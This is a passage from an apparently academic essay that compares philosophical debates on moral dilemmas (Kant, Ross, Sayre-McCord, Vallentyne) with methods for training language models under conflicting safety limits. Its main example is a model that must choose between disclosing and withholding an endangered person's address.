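In the address example, each limit is reasonable on its own, but no policy meets both. On an old and widely held view of morality, duties cannot conflict like this, so if nobody could fulfil two supposed duties together, at least one of them is not a duty. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) finds this view in Aquinas, Kant, Mill and Sidgwick, and on some readings in Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers began to challenge it only in the last sixty years or so.

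### Grounds of obligation

Kant wrote that "a conflict of duties and obligations is inconceivable". He reasoned that a duty is a necessary action, and that two opposite actions cannot both be necessary. So if you have a duty to follow one of two opposed rules, following the other is contrary to duty.

Kant offered an explanation of why people in hard cases feel pulled both ways. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he separates obligations from grounds of obligation, which are considerations that would create an obligation if nothing stood against them. Grounds can conflict, but when they do, only the stronger one creates an obligation. Someone in the model's place would have two grounds to consider, the person's privacy and the danger that person is in. If the danger is the stronger ground, the only duty is to disclose the address, so disclosing it breaks no duty.

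This doesn't help Sophie, whose grounds for saving each child are equally strong. Brink argues in *Moral conflict and its structure* (1994) that the only obligation in such a case is disjunctive: Sophie must save one child or the other, and either choice fulfils that obligation. We already think this way about milder cases. Few people would say that a donor who can afford to support only one of several good charities, or a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people, does wrong whichever she picks.

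Alan Donagan, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, held that moral rules are absolute but that each has tacit conditions built into it. "Return what you borrow" would then be shorthand for a longer rule that never applied to the friend who has lost his mind. Two absolute rules need not conflict if their conditions prevent them from requiring incompatible actions. But someone has to find the conditions, and it isn't obvious that the ones we would accept on their own merits are enough to prevent every conflict. Adding a condition just because two rules have conflicted would make the theory consistent only by stipulation.

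In "Against Moral Dilemmas" (1982), Earl Conee calls the idea that two unconditional obligations might conflict "absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible". Sayre-McCord shares this reaction but doesn't think it settles much, because it rests on principles such as "ought implies can", and believers in dilemmas can stay consistent by rejecting one of them. An argument that might persuade them has to start from something they accept.

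### Guidance

One possible argument for this view starts from the purpose of moral theory. People use moral theory to decide what to do, and they should be able to learn from it which of their options are forbidden, permissible or obligatory. A theory can fail at this by recommending incompatible actions or by recommending nothing. Thomas Hill calls the second failure a gap. Telling Sophie only that she must save each child and will do wrong whatever she does doesn't help her choose.

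Mill thought a single ultimate standard would prevent conflicts between duties, since two standards could conflict and something else would have to decide between them. Sayre-McCord points out that a theory with a single principle can still produce dilemmas. If the only principle is that everyone must always keep their promises, anyone who has made two incompatible promises faces a dilemma. He adds that if there really are several basic principles, the true theory might be an untidy one.

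The argument from guidance is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, wanting guidance doesn't show that morality always provides it. Second, the disjunctive view gives Sophie hardly any more guidance. Under it she must save one child or the other, with nothing to determine which. A believer in dilemmas can give her the same practical advice by saying that losing both children would be worse than losing either. The two sides disagree mostly about what to say of Sophie afterwards.

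A developer needs guidance more urgently than a philosopher, who can leave a dilemma unresolved, because a training run always ends with some policy. If the developer leaves a dilemma in the limits, training will still produce an answer. In the address example, the step sizes and units determined that answer.

### Fairness and blame

Sayre-McCord's own argument concerns how we judge Sophie afterwards. He calls an act wrong only if the person who did it is open to blame or ought to feel guilty. In that sense of "wrong", if Sophie faced a genuine dilemma, she deserves blame whichever child she saves. He thinks this is mistaken because it treats a victim as a wrongdoer. He compares a morality that allows such dilemmas to a God who makes it impossible for people to keep all the commandments and then condemns them for breaking one. People would have the same legitimate complaint against both.

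To turn this reaction into an argument, he takes any theory that allows dilemmas and builds its "fairer counterpart". The counterpart is the same except where the original says that an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, although she cannot do both. There it says only that she ought to do A or B:

$$O(A) \wedge O(B) \quad\longrightarrow\quad O(A \vee B)$$

Most believers in dilemmas hold that it is unfair to demand the impossible. If the original theory includes that principle, its counterpart is better by the original theory's own standards, because it drops the unfair demand and keeps everything else. The same argument applies to every such theory. So if we should believe in dilemmas only when the best moral theory allows them, we should not believe in them. Sayre-McCord admits that this claim is more ambitious than he thinks he can defend.

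Sayre-McCord's favourite objection is compatible with nearly all of his argument. Suppose two people work out what their country's law is, then draft a better one. Their draft may be fairer, but it doesn't change what the law is. Perhaps a morality without dilemmas would likewise be better, but isn't the one we have. He replies that morality differs from law because finding out what morality requires partly involves finding out which principles deserve our allegiance. Discovering a fairer set is therefore evidence that the old set was wrong.

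The argument fails if that reply does, and believers in dilemmas can resist the reply. They can agree that unfairness is evidence against a principle and still think that cases like Sophie's outweigh that evidence. Sayre-McCord himself says that the grounds need not be decisive. He also concedes that the argument fails for a theory whose basic principles strictly entail incompatible obligations, because there the dilemma can't be removed without giving up a principle.

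Two of his other replies limit what the counterpart commits us to. First, Sophie may not have done wrong, even though we would think less of her if she felt no guilt. The feeling that fits her situation may be regret, which doesn't involve believing one has done wrong, and guilt may sometimes be fitting without any wrongdoing. Second, an obligation to do A or B doesn't mean that Sophie may toss a coin, because she can have a separate duty to choose in a way that respects what is at stake.

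The complaint about fairness mostly doesn't apply to a language model. A rising multiplier makes some responses less likely, and nobody blames the policy for exceeding a limit. Sayre-McCord himself says the complaint is only as strong as the sanction is serious. The complaint applies better to people who work with the model, such as an engineer whose employer will hold her responsible for whichever limit the model exceeds.

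The disjunctive requirement does carry over. In the address example, the model would have to meet at least one of the two limits, so $p$ could be at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Ordinary training settles at $p = 0.5$, which fails even this weaker requirement. (Each single response satisfies a disjunctive duty, since it either discloses the address or withholds it, but the limits apply to averages.) The multiplier method can't handle the requirement directly, because the permitted policies no longer form a convex set. An even mixture of $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.7$, which are both permitted, gives $p = 0.5$, which is not.

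A developer could instead train one model under each limit and choose between them. But with the reward in the example, a model trained without any limits discloses 88% of the time and so already meets the failure-to-warn limit. Requiring it to meet one limit or the other would therefore change nothing. To get a sensible policy, the developer would have to add another requirement, for instance that the model exceed the other limit by as little as possible, which gives a disclosure rate of 70% or 30%.

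### Conflicts of one's own making

Aquinas accepted that a person can have duties he cannot all meet, but only *secundum quid* (in a qualified sense), because of his own earlier wrongdoing. He denied that this can happen *simpliciter* (without qualification), through the demands of morality alone. The usual example is someone who makes two promises knowing that he cannot keep both. He will now break one whatever he does, but he could have avoided this by not making the second.

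Donagan adopted this distinction and defended it in "Consistency in Rationalist Moral Systems" (1984), among other places. On his view, people can create moral conflicts for themselves, but these conflicts reveal no flaw in moral theory. The man broke the theory's rules by making the second promise. When people break some of the rules, the remaining ones may well become impossible to follow.

Hill, who also denies that genuine dilemmas exist, thinks this excuses the theory too easily, because people do wrong all the time and a theory that gives them no guidance afterwards isn't much use. He writes that each of us morally ought, at every new moment, "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on".

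A developer who sets incompatible limits closely resembles the man with two promises, though how closely depends on what the developer knew and to whom the limits were addressed. A developer who publishes both limits to users while holding a certificate of infeasibility has made two promises in bad faith, and one who never checked has been careless. But if a developer searched for a conflict, missed it, and set the limits in good faith, there may be no earlier wrong to explain the conflict in the way Donagan's account requires. And if the limits were only internal targets, the developer can change them without breaking a promise to anyone.

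Even if the developer is at fault for the conflict, neither the model nor the person waiting for a warning set the limits. If the model faces a conflict of duties at all, someone else imposed it, as the guard did with Sophie. The developer may not have chosen the limits either, since one regulator could set the privacy limit and another the limit on failures to warn. Hill's point seems more useful here. Once the model is in use, someone has to decide how it answers the next request, and the history of the limits doesn't settle that.

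### The argument from inaction

It seems that prohibitions, at least, can never conflict, because someone who does nothing breaks none of them. You can refrain from lying, stealing and killing all at once, and from any number of other things too.

The argument can be made exact for harm limits. If a refusal scores zero for every kind of harm and every limit $d_i$ is above zero, then a model that always refuses has $J_i = 0$ for every $i$, which is strictly below every limit. Slater's condition therefore holds with a margin equal to the smallest limit, and no certificate of infeasibility can exist.

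Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, build this guarantee into a system that chooses among several candidate answers to each prompt. One candidate is always a safe fallback, typically a refusal, which they treat as having no useful content and no risk. The system measures the helpfulness and risk of every other candidate relative to the fallback, then picks the mixture of candidates with the highest expected helpfulness whose expected extra risk is at most a budget $T$. The fallback has no extra risk, so choosing it always meets the budget.

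Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's algorithm returns the fallback if no mixture qualifies. With exact scores, some mixture should always qualify. With noisy scores, there may be none, because they guard against errors of up to $\varepsilon$ by cutting the budget to $T - 2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is more than half of $T$, the reduced budget is negative, and even the fallback exceeds it. Returning the fallback is still safe because it meets the original budget.

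Their example prompt asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. One answer explains how to mix ammonia and bleach, which produces a toxic gas, another says not to try, and a third suggests baking soda and vinegar. Many apparent conflicts between helpfulness and safety probably have an answer like the third, which is both helpful and safe, and a developer should look for one before concluding that two limits are incompatible.

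A refusal has zero risk here only because nobody counts the harm it does. The same paper's tests show how this can mislead. On 440 unsafe requests, two simple ranking methods applied to one of the five models gave harmful help less than 1% of the time, compared with 22% for Safety Game. Judged only by the limit on harmful help, they were the best methods tested, but they achieved this by giving low-quality refusals to almost every request.

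Formal limits can also apply to the unhelpfulness of refusals instead of to harm. In *MultiRisk*, by Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), filters check each response after the model has written it. The language-model experiment uses three scores: one for violence, weapons and self-harm; one for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy; and one for the model's uncertainty. If any score is above its threshold, the user gets "Sorry, I can't answer that." Each filter has a limit on the unhelpfulness of its refusals, and the algorithm makes each threshold as strict as that limit allows. Nothing directly caps the harm that gets through. A system could easily meet the limits on unhelpfulness by never refusing, and could exceed them by always refusing.

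Limits on harmful content alone can all be met together, and so can limits on refusals alone, but the two kinds may conflict when a developer sets both. Suppose 20% of a model's draft answers are harmful, and a perfect filter can replace any of them with a refusal. To reduce harmful answers to 5% of the total, the filter must refuse at least 15% of requests. If refusals may not exceed 10%, no filter can meet both limits, though a model that drafts fewer harmful answers might.

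Developers want models to be both safe and useful. Han's limit on over-refusal is one example, and *PolicyAlign* (2026) is another. *PolicyAlign* trains a model directly on a written safety policy but also requires it to stay useful on benign prompts and avoid unnecessary refusals. A model that stays silent does not meet that requirement.

### When inaction is wrong too

Moral philosophers can answer the argument from inaction in the same way. Doing nothing is one of the options, and it can also be wrong. If Sophie refuses to choose, for example, both of her children die.

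Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which more than one action is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which no available action is permissible. Most of the debate had treated them as one. If Sartre's student faces a dilemma at all, it is an obligation dilemma, because he ought to stay and ought to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Sophie's case as a prohibition dilemma.

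Vallentyne argues that the case against obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. One possible reason is that obligation dilemmas are contradictory if "obligatory" means that an action is permissible and every alternative to it is wrong. If staying is obligatory, then leaving is wrong. But if leaving is also obligatory, then leaving is permissible, so it would be both wrong and permissible. In a prohibition dilemma, every option is wrong. This is contradictory only if we also assume that some option must always be permissible, and whether we should assume that is the question in dispute.

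Harm limits have the form of prohibitions. Each rules out some policies, and in the address example the two limits together rule out every policy, including never disclosing anything. If these limits state real duties, they create a prohibition dilemma, and neither the appeal to inaction nor the quick contradiction argument is enough to dismiss it.

Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist can still use the argument from fairness, which applies to prohibition dilemmas as much as to obligation dilemmas. Sayre-McCord's leading example is Sophie's choice, a prohibition dilemma. The disjunctive answer is harder to accept in her case, because it implies that she may condemn either child, whereas in the donor's case it implies only that he may give to either charity. For this reason, some philosophers think the disjunctive answer works better for obligation dilemmas.

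### Feasibility as an assumption

Recent work on constrained training mostly assumes that the limits can all be met. Like Li and colleagues, Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, assume Slater's condition. They train a policy from a fixed set of human comparisons to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above a floor.

Because the condition bounds the multiplier, their algorithm only has to search between 0 and that bound, $R$. After $T$ steps, the policy falls short of the floor by at most

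$$\varepsilon + \frac{\hat{L} R}{T+1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the learned reward and $\hat{L}$ measures how sharply the average can respond to a change in the multiplier. Longer training shrinks the second term towards zero. If no policy met the floor, there would be no such $R$, and no amount of training could close the gap.

Latham and Moharrami also offer a more cautious algorithm that checks the assumption first. With one limit, it simply picks the response to each prompt that does best on the limited reward. If even that policy doesn't clear the floor by more than the possible error, the algorithm stops and reports that it could not certify the problem as feasible. They add that this doesn't prove the original problem infeasible, since the estimates may be too rough.

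With several limits, checking them one at a time is not enough. A joint check would look for the policy whose worst margin is largest:

$$m = \max_{\pi}\, \min_i\, \big(d_i - J_i(\pi)\big)$$

Slater's condition holds if $m$ is positive, and the limits cannot all be met if $m$ is negative. In the address example, the best choice is $p = 0.5$, which gives $m = -0.2$. Calculating $m$ is easy for a short list of candidate responses, but a developer would have to estimate it for everything a language model might write.

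The source of a limit also matters. In their experiment, Latham and Moharrami maximise safety subject to a floor on helpfulness. They set the floor 70% of the way from the starting policy's score to the highest score attainable with the available responses. Some policy was therefore certain to meet it, and training reduced the shortfall from 0.24 to 0.0006. This is a good way to test an algorithm, but it would be the wrong way to set a limit meant to protect people, because the floor would depend on what the model can do rather than on what anyone is owed. Latham and Moharrami note that theirs is not an externally calibrated welfare floor.

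Like Kant, the engineers treat an impossible set of requirements as a mistake in stating the requirements. But Kant was making a claim about what duties are, whereas the engineers assume Slater's condition because their proofs need it. A theorem that assumes the limits can all be met is not evidence that they always can be. The condition also doesn't specify which limit a developer should loosen when it fails. Joshi and colleagues assume feasibility too, but if no threshold in the allowed range meets a refusal budget, their algorithm picks the most permissive threshold and continues.

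When Slater's condition holds, it may do so only because the limits apply to averages. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not cover each prompt or each response. Suppose that requests like the one for the address make up 1% of a model's traffic, that the rest involve neither harm, and that the two limits of 0.3 now apply to averages over all traffic. A model that always discloses the address has an average privacy harm of 0.01 and meets both limits with at least 0.29 to spare. Yet whatever the model does, each of those requests still ends either with an address disclosed without consent or with a warning that may never arrive.

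## The view that conflicting duties can be weighed or ranked

A less drastic view than Kant's accepts that the person's privacy and the danger they are in both matter morally in the address case, but holds that one usually matters more. On this view, someone who acts on the weightier consideration does nothing wrong, so the case is not a genuine dilemma. Engineers who face limits that cannot all be met often do something similar by letting training exceed a limit and penalizing the excess.

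### Ross's pro tanto duties

W. D. Ross gave this view its standard form in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but you could prevent a serious accident by missing the appointment. Nearly everyone thinks you should miss it. A utilitarian would say you should because preventing the accident produces more good. Ross instead says that you have duties both to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that relieving distress is "more of a duty" in these circumstances.

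Ross called these prima facie duties, and many philosophers now call them pro tanto duties. A pro tanto duty has real weight, but another duty can outweigh it. Ross apologised for his term because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation. An act is a pro tanto duty because of one of its features, such as keeping a promise, but whether it is your actual duty depends on all its morally relevant features. He compared this to mechanics, where gravity pulls a body in one direction but the body's motion depends on every force acting on it.

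Ross lists duties to keep promises, repair wrongs, return favours, distribute happiness according to merit, benefit others, improve oneself, and avoid injuring anyone. He doesn't claim the list is complete. Later in the same chapter he treats merit and self-improvement as parts of a general duty to produce good, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* counts five basic duties.

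Some of these duties generally weigh more than others. Avoiding injury is more binding than conferring benefits, since we shouldn't in general kill one person to keep another alive. Promises also weigh heavily. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, Ross thinks you should keep it, though a much larger gap might justify breaking it. He says the same when both benefits would go to the person you made the promise to. The address example is similar, because the person whose privacy is at stake is also the person in danger. If a company had promised this person to keep the address private, a slight benefit to them wouldn't justify disclosing it, but saving their life probably would.

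Beyond such remarks, Ross offers no rule for comparing duties. In his view, a person studies the situation until they form a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing. He compares this to judging how beautiful a poem is on the whole, which nobody deduces from its particular merits and defects. He thinks the general principles are self-evident but verdicts on particular cases never are, so whoever acts on such a verdict takes "a moral risk".

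The outweighed duty still has consequences. Ross says that when we rightly break a promise, we feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and we have a duty to make it up somehow to the person we let down. For instance, whoever discloses the address might owe the person an account of who now has it. Multipliers have no counterpart to this duty, because they only change how likely the model is to disclose the next address and do not help the person whose address it has just disclosed.

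### Fixed rankings

Ross contrasts his view with two simpler ones. The first is that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. The second, which he attributes to Kant, is that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, may never be broken to fulfil duties like relieving distress. This amounts to a fixed ranking, in which no amount of distress can justify breaking even a trivial promise. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters matter only when the first letters match.

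A ranking of duties is predictable and needs no numbers. But if keeping promises ranks above preventing harm, you would have to keep an appointment even when breaking it would prevent an accident. A ranking also can't resolve conflicts between duties of the same rank, such as two incompatible promises.

A developer can train a model on ranked limits in stages. The developer first finds the policies that exceed the top limit by as little as possible, then narrows these to the ones that exceed the next limit by as little as possible. The reward is used only to choose among the policies that remain. If privacy comes first in the address example, $p$ can be at most 0.3, and the policy closest to meeting the failure-to-warn limit is $p = 0.3$, which meets the privacy limit and exceeds the failure-to-warn limit by 0.4. If warnings come first, $p$ is 0.7, which meets the failure-to-warn limit and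 exceeds the privacy limit by 0.4.

Ranking limits is less extreme than ranking harms. A developer who ranked the harms, with privacy first, would get $p = 0$, because any disclosure does some privacy harm. If the developer ranked the limits instead, they would only need to reduce the average privacy harm to 0.3 before turning to the failure-to-warn limit.

### A constant price for exceeding a limit

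Weighing requires some way to trade one excess against another. In training, a developer can do this by adding slack, an amount $u_i$ by which to loosen limit $i$, and charging for it. With the same price $M$ for every unit of slack, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\,u \ge 0}\; F(\pi) - M\sum_i u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le d_i + u_i$$

Adding enough slack always makes this problem feasible. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear penalty of this kind on slack corresponds to capping the multipliers at $M$. The paper uses a separate limit for every training example, but the same argument applies to limits on averages. In the Lagrangian of the relaxed problem, the slack appears only in the terms $(\lambda_i - M)\,u_i$. If some multiplier were larger than $M$, adding slack would raise the score indefinitely. The multipliers are updated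 to lower the score, so raising one above $M$ never helps. When every multiplier is at most $M$, zero slack maximizes these terms, which leaves the original Lagrangian. A developer can therefore clip the multipliers at $M$ instead of adding slack explicitly.

Han's cap of 10 on each multiplier thus also amounted to a decision that avoiding one unit of excess over any limit was worth at most 10 points of the training objective.

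In the address example, the two violations sum to 0.4 for every $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7. With equal caps, every policy in that range therefore incurs the same penalty, so the reward and the starting model determine which one training reaches. Let $p_0$ be the disclosure rate that the reward and starting model would produce without any limits. If $p_0$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, training settles at $p_0$. Otherwise it settles at the nearer end of the range, provided the caps are large enough. In the running example $p_0$ is 0.88, so any cap above about 1.2 gives $p = 0.7$, with violations of 0.4 and 0. With large enough caps, a $p_0$ of 0.9 gives the same violations.

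With caps of 10, about the first 450 updates go exactly as they would without caps, and $p$ stays at 0.5 for most of that time. Then the privacy multiplier reaches its cap while the failure-to-warn multiplier keeps rising, and disclosure climbs from 50% to nearly 70% over the next couple of hundred updates. A developer who stopped after 400 updates would release a noticeably different model from one who stopped after 800.

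Unequal caps express a difference in weight. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c - \frac{M_1 - M_2}{\beta}$$

where $M_1$ is the cap for privacy and $M_2$ the cap for failure to warn. Caps of 12 and 10 give $p = 0.5$. With caps of 13 and 10 the formula gives a value below 0.3, so training stops at 0.3, and the failure-to-warn limit takes the whole excess.

Boero and colleagues point out that a linear penalty on slack tends to loosen only a few limits. Each further unit of slack adds the same penalty as the one before, so spreading slack over more limits doesn't reduce the total. In one illustration, they fit a curve to noisy points and require it to pass close to every point. Capping the multipliers at 1.3 exempts a small fraction of the points from this requirement and makes the curve smoother. This is only a tendency, since in the address example with $p_0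 = 0.6$, the policy exceeds both limits, by 0.3 and 0.1.

Their main reason for capping is statistical. A lower cap tightens their bound on how far the result from a finite sample can be from the result for the whole population, although it also reduces the penalty for exceeding a limit. Without a cap, the largest multipliers go to cases that strongly affect the solution but are rare in the data, so a cap affects these cases first. In curve fitting these cases may just be noise, but when the limits protect people, they may be people with unusual needs. The statistical reason for a cap does not by itself morally justify giving those people less protection.

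### A price that rises with the excess

A developer can instead charge for the square of the slack, so that each further unit costs more than the last:

$$\max_{\pi,\,u \ge 0}\; F(\pi) - \kappa\sum_i u_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le d_i + u_i$$

Hounie and colleagues use such a penalty for loosening limits on individual training examples. For limits on averages, the approach dates from 2023 and is called resilient constrained learning because it tolerates badly chosen limits. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies it to forecasting models, with limits on the error at different points in the future. If the limits are too strict for any model to meet them all, training loosens them until loosening them slightly further would improve the objective only as much as it would add to the penalty.

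The squared penalty on slack also keeps the multipliers from growing without limit. For a given multiplier, the best slack is $\lambda_i/(2\kappa)$, which adds $\lambda_i^2/(4\kappa)$ to the dual objective. In the address example without the penalty, raising both multipliers by $t$ lowers the dual objective by $0.4t$, however large $t$ gets. With the penalty, the squared terms eventually outgrow this decrease, so the dual objective has a minimum.

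For $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the solution satisfies

$$c - \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{4\kappa\,(p - 0.5)}{\beta}$$

As $\kappa$ rises, $p$ approaches 0.5, where the violations are equal. In the running example, $p$ is 0.55 when $\kappa$ is 10 and about 0.505 when $\kappa$ is 100. When $\kappa$ is 1, the penalty on slack is so low that $p$ is 0.75, outside the range.

A squared penalty leads to a breach even when the limits can all be met. Suppose both limits are 0.6 again. Ordinary training settles at $p = 0.6$ and respects them both. So does training with a linear penalty of 10, because the privacy multiplier only needs to be about 1.6. With a squared penalty of 10, $p$ settles at about 0.67, because the first small breach adds almost no penalty and earns some reward. Any gain therefore justifies some breach under a squared penalty. Ross would have reason to object, because he held that a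 tiny gain does not justify breaking a promise. A linear penalty is consistent with his view, since it permits a breach only when the gain per unit exceeds $M$.

### A fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* drops the adjustable multiplier and penalises any excess at a fixed rate. It has a single cost and maximises

$$F(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J(\pi) - d\big)$$

with a constant $\lambda$ throughout. The motivation is that adjusting a multiplier is laborious and guarantees the limit only on average over the training run. In comparisons with existing methods, human evaluators preferred the resulting model about 60% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

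The paper's main theorem is that if no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, a penalty of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the violation to $\varepsilon$ or less. This is because a policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that exceeds the limit can score higher only if its extra reward exceeds its penalty. (If rewards can be negative, two policies can differ by $2R_{\max}$, so the penalty should probably be twice as large.) But the argument requires a policy that meets the limit, so it would not apply if the method had two limits and no policy met both. In the address example, the violations would still sum to at least 0.4, however large the penalty.

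With several limits, a fixed penalty leads to the same policy as allowing slack with a linear penalty, because the smallest sufficient slack equals the violation. Two penalties of 10 therefore give $p = 0.7$.

### The outcomes compared

The table gives the results for the running example, with $p_0 = 0.88$.

| Method | $p$ | Privacy violation | Failure-to-warn violation | Judgement the method contains |
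|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped multipliers, equal step sizes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | None intended |
| Caps, linear prices or fixed penalties of 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | Only the total excess matters, and reward breaks ties |
| Caps of 13 for privacy and 10 for failure to warn | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | Excess privacy harm is worse, unit for unit |
| Squared price of 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 | Reward can buy a fairly large breach |
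| Squared price of 10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | One large excess is worse than two small ones |
| Squared price of 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | The same, with little weight on reward |
| Ranking, privacy first | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | No number of missed warnings justifies exceeding the privacy limit |
| Ranking, warnings first | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | No number of disclosures justifies exceeding the failure-to-warn limit |

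A squared penalty treats violations of 0.4 and 0 as twice as bad as violations of 0.2 each, since the squares add up to 0.16 and 0.08 respectively. The penalty therefore favors an even split between the limits, which is different from sharing a burden fairly among people. Out of 100 people in danger, $p = 0.5$ means that 50 have their address disclosed and 50 may never get the warning. With $p = 0.7$, the numbers are 70 and 30. In both cases, each person suffers exactly one of the two harms, so the even split doesn't make anyone's share smaller.

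The even split may still be preferable, for example if people stop trusting a privacy rule altogether once a model breaks it often enough. But if missing a warning is worse for a person than having their address disclosed, as it usually would be, the even split is the worse outcome. A developer who chooses the squared penalty because it trains smoothly favors the even split without having considered whether it is better.

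When each person has their own limit, however, a linear penalty tends to impose large breaches on a few people, while a squared penalty imposes smaller ones on many. The choice of penalty then affects who bears the harm, and philosophers disagree about who should.

### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 problems that test how well trained agents follow a ranking of norms. Most are variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it or stops it at the cost of fewer lives. The agent is a robot on a grid. It can walk, pull levers and push people. It earns a reward for reaching its destination quickly, which is separate from its moral score.

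Each norm has a score between 0 and 1 for how well a policy complies with it, and a "force" that gives its place in the ranking. No two norms may have the same force. To turn the ranking into a single number, Rosen and colleagues take a weighted average of the scores. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and every norm above it has the weight

$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\delta}\left(\sum_{j \ge i} w_j + 1\right)$$

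where $\delta$ is the smallest difference in a score that matters, for example 0.01. With two norms the weights are 200 and 1. They grow quickly, to 20,200 for the top norm out of three and about 21 billion for the top norm out of six. An improvement of 0.01 in a norm's score then outweighs anything that could happen to the norms below it.

In one problem, a trolley will kill five people if the robot does nothing. The robot can divert the trolley towards three people, or push one bystander in front of it. The two norms are to avoid causing harm by pushing and to minimise deaths. The formula gives these scores:

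| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When avoiding personal harm is ranked first, letting five people die instead of three lowers the score by only 0.002. The score orders the outcomes correctly under that ranking, but a reader who saw only a score of 0.995 could not tell that two people had died needlessly. A random agent scored 0.955 on one of the problems, perhaps because random moves rarely push anyone.

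Rosen and colleagues tested five kinds of agent under four rankings. One ranking minimises harm to humans first, then animals, then robots. Another puts avoiding direct personal harm above minimising total harm for each of these groups. The other two add the agent's own safety. The main results cover 14 combinations of ranking and problem:

| Agent | Lowest score | Highest score | Combinations in which it beat random actions |
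|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.019 | 0.520 | 2 of 14 |
| Adjustable multiplier | 0.019 | 0.764 | 1 of 14 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.470 | 0.906 | 12 of 14 |
| Task reward minus a weighted moral cost | 0.786 | 0.996 | 14 of 14 |
| Random actions | 0.051 | 0.955 | – |

The agent with an adjustable multiplier, the closest relative of the training methods for language models, did very badly. But it had one limit on a single cost that combined all the norms, so its performance doesn't show that separate multipliers fail when limits conflict. The agent with a weighted moral cost did best in every combination. It uses a fixed weight, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* does, though here experts shaped the reward. Both this agent and constrained policy optimisation, another algorithm that maximises reward under a cost limit, often neglected the lower norms in favour of the highest ones,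 as a ranking requires. The results therefore show how faithfully an agent follows a ranking, but not whether anyone should follow it.

Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can't represent tragic dilemmas between norms of equal force. It couldn't represent Sophie's choice, for example, because it would have to rank one of her children above the other.

### Ordering reasons instead of costs

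All these methods put numbers on harm. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) object that this assumes the moral quality of an action is a quantity and leaves the agent's actions without an explicit justification. They propose an agent that ranks reasons, using the philosopher John Horty's logic. Each reason is a rule that leads from a fact to an action, and some rules have priority over others. A rule is binding if its fact holds and no rule with higher priority requires something incompatible.

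One example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If someone is standing on the bridge, the robot has a reason to wait, since it would otherwise push them into the water. If someone is drowning, it has a reason to rescue them. When the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person in the water, the robot can't both wait and attempt the rescue. If the rescue rule has priority, the logic requires rescue. If neither rule has priority, the logic yields two acceptable sets of obligations, and the robot picks one at random and follows all of it. The module that does this removes every action that conflicts with the chosen obligations, and the policy from ordinary training picks among the rest.

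The robot learns its reasons from a "moral judge", who may be a person. If the robot waits, the judge may object that it should have attempted the rescue because someone was drowning. The robot then adds this reason as a rule, if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it acted on. One correction is enough to change its behaviour in all similar cases.

Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In initial tests, the agent learned its obligations from feedback and then met them. The design treats prohibitions and tasks differently. A filter can stop the robot from pushing people, but the robot needs separate training to carry out a rescue.

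In the address example, one rule would support withholding the address because consent is lacking, and another would support disclosing it because of the danger. If neither rule had priority, the model would choose at random and disclose the address half the time. Uncapped multipliers with equal step sizes produce the same rate, but with the rules a developer could point to a reason for each response. If the danger rule had priority, the model would disclose the address every time.

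Ross would probably approve of the reasons but not the order. In his view, danger may outweigh privacy in one case and not in another, depending on how serious each is. Suppose a judge rules for disclosure when someone's life is at risk, and against it when the only danger is a parking fine. If the model records both situations as "danger", the two rulings rank each rule above the other, so no order fits both. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, but this judge is consistent and the recorded facts are too coarse. The model would need separate rules for mortal danger and for parking fines, and a new rule for every other distinction a Rossian judge might draw.

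Designers also disagree about how to rank duties. Dargasz suggests that pushing someone off the bridge to save another person from drowning is arguably sound, but two of the rankings in MoralityGym put avoiding direct personal harm first, as Ross generally would.

### Where the weights come from

John Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is "half a conception". If two people disagree about whether danger outweighs privacy, Ross gives them no way to settle it except to look at the case again.

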